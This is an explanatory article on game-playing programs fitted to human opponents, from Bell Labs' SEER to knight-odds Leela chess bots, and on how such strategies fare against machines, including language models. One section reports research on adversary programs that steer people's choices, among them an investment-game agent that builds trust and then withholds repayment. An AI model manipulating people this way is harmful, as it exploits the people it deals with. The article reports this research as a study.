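# Strategies tuned to human opponents, and what happens when the opponent is a machine

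## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A strategy tuned to human opponents exploits habits and mistakes common among people. Designers have built such strategies for guessing games, poker and chess, and they can do better against people than theoretically sound play does. But programs now also play, bargain and cooperate with other programs, which may lack those habits and have different ones. Researchers study how well a human-tuned strategy does against a machine, and how well a program that has practised only with machines does with people.

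An early example is SEER (SEquence Extrapolating Robot), a relay machine that David Hagelbarger built at Bell Laboratories in the 1950s to play matching pennies against his colleagues. Both players secretly chose heads or tails, and SEER won a penny if the choices matched and lost one if they differed. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that SEER won 5,218 of 9,795 plays. That is only about 53%, but fair coin flips would produce that many wins less than once in a billion tries.

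The design relied on people being bad at acting randomly. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes the mechanism. SEER distinguished eight situations, according to whether it had won the play before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it had won the last play. For each situation, a counter from −3 to +3 recorded whether repeating or changing would have won on earlier occasions. If SEER had won on both of its last two visits to a situation, it followed the counter. If it had won on one of them, it followed the counter with three-to-one odds, and if it had lost on both, it chose at random. A colleague who tended to switch sides after losing twice would push the relevant counter steadily in one direction, and SEER would start winning.

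Such a machine breaks even on average against someone who chooses by flipping a coin, because there is no pattern to exploit, whatever its counters hold. It can do worse against someone who knows its wiring. After two wins in a situation, its next choice there is fixed, so an opponent who keeps the same counters can predict that choice and make the opposite one.

Bell Labs also tried SEER against another machine. Claude Shannon had built a simplified version with about half as many relays, and an umpire device connected the two for several thousand plays. Shannon's machine won by about 55 to 45. When Breazu and colleagues rebuilt both in software, they got nearly the same score, an average of 55.8 to 44.2 over ten games of 100 plays. So SEER, which beat people, lost to a machine that was also designed to play people rather than SEER. A plausible reason is that Shannon's machine adapted faster.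 It changed its prediction after two observations, while a SEER counter at +3 needs four to change sign.

### What a strategy gains and what it risks

Shannon remarked in a 1953 memo that his machine was closer to Edgar Allan Poe's way of playing the game than to John von Neumann's (LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* reproduces the memo's opening). Poe's character in "The Purloined Letter" wins by reading the opponent. Von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, looked for a way to play that is safe against any opponent. We can put numbers on the difference using a few terms from game theory.

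A *policy*, or strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Always show heads" is a policy, and so is SEER's whole scheme of counters. The *counterpart* is the person or machine the program plays with or against. A *human model* is a program that imitates how people act, usually after training on records of human play. A very crude human model for matching pennies would show heads 60% of the time.

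Suppose the player who wants a match shows heads with probability p, and the counterpart shows heads with probability q. The matcher then wins (2p − 1)(2q − 1) pennies per play on average. If q is 0.6, the matcher's *best response*, the policy that earns the most against a given counterpart, is to show heads every time, for an average of 0.2. If p and q are both 0.5, neither player can gain by changing alone, and a set of policies with that property is a *Nash equilibrium*. The *value of the game* is what a player earns on average when both sides play an equilibrium, which is zero in matching pennies.

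*Exploitation* is how much more than the value a policy earns from a particular opponent. Always-heads exploits the 60% player for 0.2 pennies a play, and SEER exploited the Bell Labs staff for about 0.065. *Exploitability* is how much less than the value a policy earns against its worst-case opponent. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, write the exploitability of a policy σ₁ as

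max over σ₂ of [ v₁ − u₁(σ₁, σ₂) ],

where σ₂ ranges over every policy the opponent might use, v₁ is the value of the game to the first player, and u₁ is what that player earns on average. For always-heads the worst opponent is one who always shows tails, so its exploitability is a full penny per play. A matcher can compromise by showing heads 75% of the time, which wins 0.1 from the 60% player and risks 0.5. Against that player, in this tiny game, the risk is always five times the gain.

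Even an opponent who isn't the worst case can turn the gain into a loss. If the next opponent happens to favour tails by the same 60–40 margin, always playing heads loses 0.2 per play on average. Johanson and colleagues call best responses brittle because they can do badly whenever the model of the opponent is wrong.

In large games exploitability is hard to compute, because it requires finding the opponent against which the program does worst. St-Pierre, Hoock and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Reinforcing a Game AI*, often use a simpler stand-in, such as the program's worst result against an available set of opponents. This can only understate the true figure, because the program may do even worse against an opponent outside the set. They also describe how a designer can produce a brittle program without intending to exploit anyone. If the designer accepts every change that raises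 the win rate against program X, the result may be excellent against X and poor against program Y. They call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its own data too closely.

### Two directions of change

A program often trains with one population of counterparts and then meets another. This causes a *distribution shift*, the machine-learning term for a difference between the situations a program meets in training and those it meets in use. For example, a poker program that has practised only with bets of $100 and $200 faces a small distribution shift when somebody bets $150.

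In one direction, a strategy tuned to people faces a machine. Examples are SEER and chess programs that give odds, which start without a piece and rely on human errors to win it back. If the machine doesn't make those errors, the program's winnings shrink towards the value of the game. They can also fall below it, because tuning a program to profit from human errors usually makes it somewhat exploitable, and a machine may find that weakness by search or happen to exploit it through its usual play.

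The reverse case is a strategy learned against machines and then used against people. Many strong programs learn by *self-play*, in which they play against copies or earlier versions of themselves. Brown and Sandholm (2019) used it for the core of Pluribus, a program for six-player poker. Pluribus began by playing at random and gradually shifted towards the actions that did better against its earlier versions, without using any data from hands played by humans. Such a program has had no practice with human mistakes or customs, and whether that hurts it depends on the game.

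Sometimes the program itself causes the shift. In a position paper, *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that the harder a program exploits regularities in other players' past behavior, the more reason those players have to abandon them. The argument applies only if the other players can notice the exploitation and respond. A frozen program never will, a person might after losing enough rounds, and a continually retrained program might do it sooner.

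### Why the kind of game matters

The safest setting is the two-player zero-sum game, in which one player wins whatever the other loses. An equilibrium policy there does not lose on average to any person or machine, provided the rules favour neither seat or the players alternate seats. The players also do not have to agree on anything beforehand. A game may have several equilibria, but each player can take a policy from a different one and the pair still forms an equilibrium with the same value, as Johanson and colleagues note.

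An equilibrium policy is safe in this sense, but it doesn't try to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move a third of the time guarantees that on average you neither lose to anyone nor beat anyone. In more complicated games, an equilibrium policy can win without trying to exploit its opponent. Brown and Sandholm point out that in two-player poker, an opponent who picks bad actions loses money to such a policy. They add that a program that moves away from the equilibrium to exploit someone can generally be exploited in turn. The safety guarantee holds only for a true equilibrium. Self-play in a game as large as Go reaches at best an approximation, and attacks on strong Go programs have shown that a winning program can be far from safe.

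This largely explains why programs trained only with machines can do so well against people in competitive games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a small decision tree. The program plans for a perfect opponent and picks the branch where that opponent would hold it to 3 points. The human then makes a mistake, so the program gets 7 points, more than it would have got if its assumption about the human had been right.

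The guarantee disappears with a third player. Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Three players standing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees are in equilibrium, but so is any rotation of that arrangement, so there are infinitely many equilibria. Suppose the first and third players stand at 0 and 240 degrees, but the second has computed the arrangement rotated back by 60 degrees and stands at 60. Every player has followed an equilibrium policy, yet the first player's nearest rival is half as far away as planned. Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker* states that a player can lose with an exact equilibrium policy as a result.

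Exploitability also becomes harder to define for a single program. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) define it for a whole set of policies at once, as the most that any one player could gain by switching policies. For Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm aimed for a program that consistently beats elite human professionals, rather than for an equilibrium. That is a reasonable goal, but playing a table of unfamiliar machines would be a separate test.

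In the competitive game, a program that assumed the other player was perfect could not be hurt by that player's mistakes, but in a cooperative game it can. Carroll and colleagues draw a companion tree in which both players receive the same payoff. The program heads for the branch worth 8, which requires its partner to choose well. The partner chooses badly, and they both get 1, the worst outcome on the tree.

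Partners can fail together even when neither makes a mistake, because cooperation often depends on a *convention*. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, such as driving on the left, and it works only if the others follow it too. Carroll and colleagues mention programs for the cooperative card game Hanabi that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. The hint worked between those programs, but no person would immediately understand it. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give language as the clearest case. Programs that learned to talk to each other from scratch would almost certainly not end up speaking English, even with unlimited computing power, because any other shared code can serve them just as well. A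 program that has learned human conventions has the same problem with a machine that uses different ones.

Many games mix these features. Diplomacy, a board game of conquest for seven players, is competitive overall, but a player who cannot coordinate with anyone does badly. In bargaining, the parties share an interest in reaching a deal but have opposed interests over its terms.

### Why one strength rating can mislead

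Asking which program is stronger is enough if "beats" is *transitive*, meaning that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. In rock-paper-scissors, "beats" is *non-transitive*, because rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper, and paper beats rock. Such a loop is called a cycle.

The best-known rating system, Elo, was designed for chess. It gives each player one number and predicts the result of a match from the difference between the two players' numbers. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that it is also widely used to rank language models. If one player always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors, each beats one rival and loses to the other. With equal numbers of games, all three get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even contest in matches whose results are certain. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) calls ratings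 in such a game entirely uninformative. This problem can't be detected from the ratings alone. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) shows that the system still has a unique fixed point when its assumptions fail, so enough games will produce ratings whether or not the ratings mean anything.

Elo can also mispredict results when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. Ratings fitted to the first two pairings would give A only about a 57% chance against C, because Elo adds up the two small differences. There is some disagreement over which failure matters more. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) is subtitled "Real-World Games, are Transitive, not Additive", while *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* cites violations of transitivity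 among Go programs and in records of human chess. Either failure is enough to make a program's old rating a poor guide when it moves from one population of opponents to another.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, describe where the cycles occur. They picture a game as a spinning top, with skill as the vertical axis and the width at each height showing how much strategies of that skill cycle. The top is narrow at the highest level, where style counts for less, and very wide in the middle. They prove part of this account. If each player can pass n bits of information through their moves before the result is settled, then for any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle, the game contains about 2ⁿ strategies that produce it. Tic-tac-toe has room for 47 such strategies, and Go has a cycle at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies long.

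The strategies in these enormous cycles aim neither to win nor to lose, and people hardly ever play them. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that the cycles may affect training algorithms far more than they affect humans, since an algorithm given the goal of beating a certain set of opponents can achieve it with a strategy that is weak against everyone else. A program with a long record against people has therefore been tested only on the styles that people use, and a machine opponent may play in a style that no person would.

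## How a program is fitted to human opponents

SEER learned its opponents' habits while it played them. Most later designers instead follow roughly these steps. They collect records of human play, train a human model on them, find a policy that does well against the model, and then try that policy on people. They use a model because a program usually learns a good response by trial and error. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, who built programs to steer people's choices, judged it unfeasible to train the programs directly on people, because people respond slowly and training would take a huge number of samples (*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, 2020).

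Chess has the best-documented example, a family of programs that start a piece down and still beat grandmasters.

### A model of how people play chess

Lichess, a free chess site, keeps records of games by players from beginners to world champions. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used these records to build Maia, a model of human play. Maia uses the neural network design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program, but learns to pick the move that the person in the record made, whereas AlphaZero learns to pick the best move. They trained nine versions on 12 million games each, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. The average Lichess rating was about 1500.

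They then tested the versions on games left out of the training. The best one predicted 52.9% of human moves. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method, predicted at most 46%, and Stockfish, the leading traditional engine, 41%. Each version of Maia also did best on players near its own band. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg weakened Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it looked, the strongest version still gave better predictions than the weaker ones, even for a fairly weak player. So an engine that plays at a beginner's level doesn't necessarily make the same mistakes as a human beginner, and a program fitted to it could learn to exploit mistakes that people don't make.

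Maia chooses its move without looking ahead. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small search, its accuracy in predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

A model that is wrong about nearly half of all moves can still be useful, because a program can respond to the model's probabilities for different moves, not just to the most likely one. If a third of players at some level would fall for a trap, the program can gain on average by setting it, without knowing whether its opponent is one of them. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting large errors, which help an opponent most.

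*A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia imitates human moves without explicitly modeling the thinking behind them. So its predictions could be less reliable in positions that are rare in ordinary games, such as those where one side starts without a queen.

### Contempt

Ordinary chess engines are badly suited to giving odds, such as starting the game without a knight. A player who is a knight down should lose to a perfect opponent whatever they play, so an engine that assumes perfect replies has little basis for choosing one losing move over another. It may trade pieces, which makes the opponent's extra knight count for more.

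The traditional method is a setting called contempt, which makes a chess engine evaluate positions as if its opponent were weaker. The neural network in the engine Leela Chess Zero estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) describes a version of contempt that adjusts these estimates using both players' ratings, which the user enters. In *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains this as telling Leela that its opponent is rated, say, 400 points lower and asking how to get the best winning chances against that player.

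The first Leela program to give knight odds on Lichess used this method. Its operators set the human's strength at 2800 and Leela's at 3300, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess*. This is a very crude human model, because it represents how much weaker the opponent is but not which mistakes people tend to make. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reports that the program still won 178 games and drew 2 against players with an average rating of 2560, with one minute each plus one second per move.

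Contempt worked less well with larger handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that play deteriorated quickly as more pieces were removed, and that when Leela lacked a bishop, the network seemed to "hallucinate" it back onto the board. The network had learned from games with a full set of pieces, and contempt changed only how the search used its estimates.

### Fine-tuning against human-like networks

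In 2024 the volunteers behind these programs began to fine-tune Leela's networks, which means training an existing network further on a smaller set of specialised games. In these games, a Leela network played a piece down against a network that imitated strong human play. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes and runs the programs, writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the first human-like opponents included two Maia networks and two called Elite, and that members of the group later made their own. Various odds networks needed 100,000 to 500,000 games. Kaufman thinks training from scratch would take millions, though it might eventually produce something stronger.

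The two sides never swap colours in these games. Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of them, explains in the same thread that the network therefore learns to give odds with one colour and to play like a human with the other. This lets the program look ahead for moves whose refutations a person would probably miss. As a side effect, the network always treats White as the stronger player, so to give odds as Black, the program has to swap the colours before it passes a position to the network.

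Kaufman says the fine-tuned networks were much stronger than Leela with contempt alone. They also needed less search to find reasonable moves, because they already contained some information about what people find difficult.

### Search contempt

There was still a problem with the search. Leela looks ahead by growing a tree of possible continuations, one visit at a time. On each visit it goes down the tree, and at each position it follows the move with the highest value of

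Q(s, a) + U(s, a),

where Q is the average result so far of playing move a in position s, and U is a bonus for moves that the network favours but the search has rarely tried. The search uses the same rule for the opponent's moves, with results counted from the opponent's side. As it continues, more and more visits therefore go to the opponent's best replies. The imagined opponent eventually finds the answer to every trap, and Leela stops setting them.

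A longer search can therefore make Leela worse at giving odds. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that the operators had to limit Leela to around 800 positions per move when it played a queen down and 20,000 when it played a knight down.

Joshi's solution is to stop the imagined opponent from improving. At each position where the opponent is to move, the search proceeds normally for a fixed number of visits, N_scl. It then freezes the proportions in which those visits were distributed. On every later visit, it picks reply a with probability

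N_scl(s, a) / N_scl,

where N_scl(s, a) is the number of visits that reply a had received when the freeze began. Leela's own moves still follow the usual rule.

Suppose the limit is 10, and seven of the first ten visits go to a natural-looking capture and three to a quiet move. The search then finds that the capture loses a rook. An ordinary search would shift almost all later visits to the quiet move, and the trap would look worthless. With search contempt, 70% of later visits still go to the capture, so the trap keeps most of its value. Leela can use the rest of the search to find the best way to exploit it.

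Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against one fixed opponent, and obtained these winning percentages:

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

The ordinary search got worse between 800 and 20,000 positions, while search contempt kept improving. Joshi does not identify the opponent, so we can't tell from the table whether the gain depends on the opponent making human-like mistakes. But Joshi reports that the Leela programs gained about 150 Elo points against people online after adopting search contempt.

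An example from ordinary chess, with no piece missing, shows the method's risk. With the limit set at 5 visits, search contempt chose a pawn move that led to a position the network scored at 0.004, on a scale where 1 is a win for White, 0 is a draw and −1 is a win for Black. The true score was about −0.82, close to lost for White, who had just moved. Ordinary search chose a rook move that kept the game level. The pawn move is good only if the opponent misses the refutation, which an engine that searches thousands of positions would probably find.

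Later versions of the odds programs reduce this risk. Mcgowan says they now use the ordinary method for part of each search, to prevent most of the blunders that a low limit causes, and the frozen replies for the rest. The search still eventually refutes its own tricks and stops trying them, a problem the group would like to fix.

### Results against people

The result of an odds chess game depends heavily on both the handicap and the time allowed. Extra time helps the weaker player much more than the player giving odds, so a result from a fast game doesn't carry over to a slow one.

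The well-known match with the slowest time control was played in 2024, when a fine-tuned version of Leela gave knight odds to the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Each side had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. Another engine, Komodo Dragon, had the best earlier result at that handicap and speed, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses across three matches with grandmasters. The comparison is rough because the opponents were different and Lenderman's match was unofficial.

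In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, played the knight-odds program Leela with 3 minutes each plus 2 seconds per move. He lost 14 to 2, winning the first game, drawing two and losing the other thirteen, as Kaufman (2025) reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*. His 12.5% was a good score by human standards, since players in the world's top 50 had managed only 4% in 80 games against the same version, according to Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*. Kaufman guessed that Nakamura would be about level with the program at 10 minutes plus 5 seconds, but another forum member doubted that the extra time would matter that much.

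Nakamura later played at rook odds, at the same speed, and lost 9.5 to 4.5. Kaufman (2025) notes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to help more. They drew a third match, in which Leela gave queen odds in even faster games.

In 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could make a winning score over 30 consecutive games against a program that gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the program scored over 86% in the first 300 games, most of which allowed three minutes a side with no extra time per move. Kaufman then added a second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, won by 20 to 14. Nobody else made an even score. The program had no network trained for this handicap and used one made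 for rook odds.

The programs are very strong against people in these matches, but the results do not separate the effect of fitting them to human opponents from their general strength. Leela is far stronger than any human in ordinary chess, and it would keep some of that strength without a knight, even with no special tuning. The evidence that fitting helps comes from comparisons between versions, such as Joshi's 150-point Elo difference and Kaufman's account of the gain from fine-tuning.

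### Do the odds programs do worse against engines?

After Nakamura's rook-odds match, forum member M Ansari argued that Leela was tuned to play the "trickiest" move rather than the strongest. Ansari wrote that this works very well against humans but "probably not so well against other engines".

Kaufman disagreed, arguing that a player who is behind should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because it is better to be down 9 to 8 than 5 to 4. Kaufman said that in the group's tests against programs trained on human games, the odds programs were far better than any normal engine at giving odds. Against traditional engines the advantage was probably smaller, "but still clearly true".

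Ansari and Kaufman are partly answering different questions. Ansari compares the same program's performance against people and against engines. Kaufman compares a fitted program with a normal engine when both give odds to the same opponent. A fitted program could beat the normal engine in that comparison and still lose much of its edge when it plays machines instead of people. Kaufman's remark that the advantage is probably smaller against traditional engines suggests that it does.

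The program probably also learns two kinds of skill from the tuning. Keeping pieces on the board helps against any opponent who might make a mistake later, but a trap that relies on people overlooking a particular kind of move works only against opponents who overlook it too.

The programs have so far been tested mostly against people and networks that imitate people. Kaufman reports that they had played a million games on Lichess by December 2025, and that the group chooses new versions mainly by playing them against the human-like networks. These networks seem to be reasonable stand-ins for people, since one update gained about 50 Elo points against them and early results suggested a similar or larger gain against people.

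Neither Kaufman nor Ansari gives any figures for traditional engines. Joshi ran a match between two machines in ordinary chess, and search contempt beat ordinary search by 37 wins to 17, with 46 draws. But the ordinary search chose its moves with extra randomness, a setting meant for generating varied training games, so the match didn't test search contempt against an engine at full strength.

A match against a full-strength engine with an extra knight would also show little, because the engine would probably win whatever the odds-giver did. A better test would be to weaken a traditional engine until it was level with a given group of people in ordinary chess, then give the engine and the people the same odds. If the fitted program's advantage over a normal engine as odds-giver were much smaller against the weakened engine than against the people, Ansari would be largely right.

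### Steering people's choices

Dezfouli and colleagues tested a fitted program on a kind of opponent it was not fitted to, though in simulation and with much simpler tasks than chess. They first trained a small neural network to predict people's choices from their earlier choices and rewards. Then they froze this model and trained a second program, the *adversary*, to push the model's choices in a chosen direction. Finally, they tried the adversary on new people recruited online.

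In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward, and it tried to make people prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it couldn't simply assign more rewards to the target.

The human model was fitted to the choices of 484 people. The adversary got the model to choose the target 76.4% of the time, and then got 157 new people to choose it 70% of the time. Both options had the same number of rewards, so people responding only to that number would have chosen the target about 50% of the time. The adversary's gain over that baseline was about three quarters as large with people as with the model. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of people may have differed.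 They also warn that an adversary can push a human model into situations absent from its training data, where its predictions may be poor.

The adversary relied mainly on the timing of rewards. It often began with a run of rewards on the target. Once a person had settled on that square, it assigned rewards to the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it, so those rewards went unseen. One simulated player tended to switch back to the target after an unrewarded try of the other square. The adversary put a reward on the other square just after each such try.

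The same method worked in two other tasks, though the size of the effect differed. In one, people had to press a key for a common signal and hold back for a rare one. The adversary could only choose when the rare signals appeared, and had no information about how the person was doing. Excluding people who made 32 or more errors, its schedule raised average errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials.

The other was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could send some of them to the adversary. The experimenters tripled whatever the person sent, and the adversary decided how much to return. One version, trained to earn as much as it could, repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Another version, trained to equalise the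 two players' earnings, reduced the gap between them. A model of human behaviour can help a program cooperate with people as well as exploit them.

Some people are harder to steer than others. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues) studied adversarial reward schedules in the two-square task and the key-pressing task, and classified 36% of subjects as resistant. Subjects' behaviour beforehand partly predicted how susceptible they were. An average of 70% can therefore hide large differences between individuals.

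A learned model is not always the best way to find a human weakness. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* reports on a competition to design reward schedules for a similar task. The winning algorithm was an intuitive attempt to use people's attraction to regular patterns, and it had no formal model of how people choose.

To test adversaries on the wrong opponent, Dezfouli and colleagues used *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each option gives and updates the estimate after every reward. They trained a model on the choices of 1,000 simulated Q-learners and fitted a separate adversary to it. That adversary got the model to choose the target 73.8% of the time. When the researchers swapped the adversaries, the one fitted to people got the Q-learning model to choose the target only 55.2% of the time, and the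 one fitted to Q-learners got the human model to choose it 58.1% of the time.

The human-fitted adversary's gain over the 50% baseline shrank by about four fifths when it faced the machine learner. The two adversaries had learned quite different tactics. A few early rewards on the target were enough to keep Q-learners choosing it, as long as the other square gave no rewards during that period. The human-fitted adversary typically gave more of its rewards at the start.

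No people took part in the swapped tests, and a Q-learner is a very simple machine. Unlike an opponent in poker or chess, it could not exploit the adversary in return, so at worst the adversary's influence would fail or backfire. Even without the risk of being exploited, most of what the adversary had gained from being fitted to people was of no use against a different kind of learner.

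## How machine opponents behave differently from people

There is little reason to expect a simple algorithm like Dezfouli and colleagues' Q-learner to share human habits, but language models might have picked them up from the enormous amounts of human writing they are trained on. Several researchers have tested this by having people and language models play the same games.

### Rock-paper-scissors against fifteen bots

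In repeated rock-paper-scissors, a player can win consistently only by finding a pattern in the opponent's moves. In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (Brockbank and Vul, 2024), 411 people each played 300 rounds against one of 15 simple bots.

Seven of the bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time and made one of the other two moves the rest of the time. A perfect opponent would therefore win 90% of rounds, and a random one a third. People did well only when the rule was very simple:

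| What the bot's move depended on | Number of bots | People's average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One player's previous move | 4 | 59.1% to 66.5% |
| The bot's previous move and the last result | 2 | 39.7% and 41.3% |
| The last result and the bot's previous two moves | 1 | 34.1% |

One of the four easy bots was programmed to play the move that would have beaten its own last one, so it cycled from rock to paper to scissors. The two bots in the middle row followed different rules after a win, a loss and a tie. People beat them reliably only after ties, which suggests that people had learned only that part of the rule.

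The other eight bots looked for patterns in the person's moves and played to beat the move they predicted, much as SEER did. People beat three of the bots that tracked simpler patterns but lost to the three that tracked the most complicated patterns. Of the 46 people who faced one of the two most successful bots, only 8 broke even or better.

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four language models play the same games. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B, a smaller model that anyone can download. Each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against every bot, with instructions based on those given to people.

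The Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did, and the gap was especially clear against the two fixed bots in the middle row of the table. The stronger models mainly learned faster, and people eventually reached a similar win rate. GPT OSS got worse as its games went on, and Wang and colleagues suspect it could not use the growing record of past moves.

The pattern-seeking bots are the closest thing here to a strategy that exploits human habits. The two hardest bots beat people and GPT OSS but not the Gemini models or GPT 5.1, which scored slightly better than chance. Any patterns the bots found in people's moves did not help them beat these stronger models.

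The comparison was uneven in that the models received a written record of every earlier round, while people saw the result of the latest round and had to remember the others. But memory may not be the main obstacle for people. Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition*, used a computational model to study how people reason in this task. The model won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven fixed bots when they described the bots' strategies to it in words. They concluded that the main difficulty is thinking of the right hypothesis.

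### What the players seem to be doing

To find out how the players differed, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Here, a program scored well if it was simple and accurately predicted a player's next move. The search began with a program that gave each move a one-in-three chance. For people and for each language model, the researchers picked the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

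All five programs have two main parts. The first is a table of how well each move has worked. Every program except the one for GPT OSS keeps separate values for each combination of the two players' last moves. The second is a model that predicts the opponent's next move and favours the reply that beats it.

The biggest difference is in the opponent model. For people and GPT OSS, it has three numbers, which track how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors. For the Gemini models, it has nine, because it tracks how often each move follows each possible previous move. For GPT 5.1, it has 27, because it accounts for the opponent's previous two moves.

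The bot that cycles through the three moves plays each about equally often, so the human program's three numbers don't reveal the pattern, while a nine-number model can quickly pick it up. The human program can still learn to beat this bot from its table of payoffs, but it has to try a move to find out what that move earns. The programs for the language models also work out what the moves they didn't choose would have earned. Both differences would help explain why the stronger models learned faster.

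The programs for people, both Gemini models and GPT OSS all include a tendency to repeat the last move, but the program for GPT 5.1 does not. None of the five programs accounts for the possibility that the opponent is modelling the player in return.

Even after Wang and colleagues refitted the human program's numerical settings to each language model's games, it predicted those games less well than the program evolved for that model. The programs for the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 each predicted the play of the other models in that group well. A designer with a good model of human play would therefore need a new one for these machines, but might not need a separate one for each. The researchers present the programs as hypotheses that fit the data, not as proven mechanisms, and the human program describes an average person.

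### Habits that machines exaggerate

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested six earlier models: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They found that the models followed human rules of thumb, but more rigidly than people do.

In rock-paper-scissors, the next move depended on the last result for 36 of 90 people and in 63 of 126 model runs. These people followed a variety of rules, but many of the models tended to respond to a loss by switching to the move their last move would have beaten, such as from rock to scissors. GPT-4o and o1 did this after more than 70% of their losses. An opponent who noticed could beat the model's rock with paper, play rock next, and win more than 70% of those follow-up rounds.

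Zheng and colleagues also had the models play 50-round games against two bots that followed their own rules 80% of the time after a win or a loss. They compared the results with those of people in an earlier experiment:

| The bot's usual behaviour | People's wins minus losses | Models' wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a winning move; after a loss, switches to the move that beats its last one | +2.01 | +4.50 |
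| After a win, switches to the move its last one would have beaten; repeats a losing move | +6.42 | −6.44 |

The models' habit after a loss probably explains much of this. Suppose the first bot beats a model's rock with paper. The bot then plays paper again, and the model switches to scissors and wins. If the second bot wins the same way, it switches to rock just as the model switches to scissors, so the bot wins again. The model keeps losing as long as both follow their rules.

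People adapted to the second bot by repeating their winning moves over 20 percentage points more often than against the first, which is the right response to a bot that sticks with a losing move. The models barely changed their behaviour. Their results varied widely around their average. Claude 3.7 roughly broke even with the second bot, while DeepSeek-R1 finished 20 wins behind, though each model played only three games against each bot.

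A machine may lack a human habit, share it or exaggerate it, so a strategy built on that habit may fail, work about as well as it does against people, or work better. The result can change from one generation of models to the next. Wang and colleagues note that in a ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors, an earlier team found GPT-3.5 no better than random play and GPT-4 worse than people. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested in both studies.

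Machines can also have quirks that people lack. Zheng and colleagues found one in the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In their version, each player got 65 points if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 100 and the other got 10. Defecting therefore earns more points in a single round, whatever the other player does, but the prospect of further rounds can make cooperation worthwhile.

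The researchers described a one-round game either as lasting exactly one round or as having a zero probability of continuing after each round. People cooperated about equally often under both descriptions, 10.3% and 9.2% of the time. The models cooperated 16% of the time under the first and 33% under the second, apparently because the second wording suggested that more rounds might follow. When the probability of another round rose from 50% to 75%, people's cooperation rose from 27% to 38%, while the models' stayed at about 38%.

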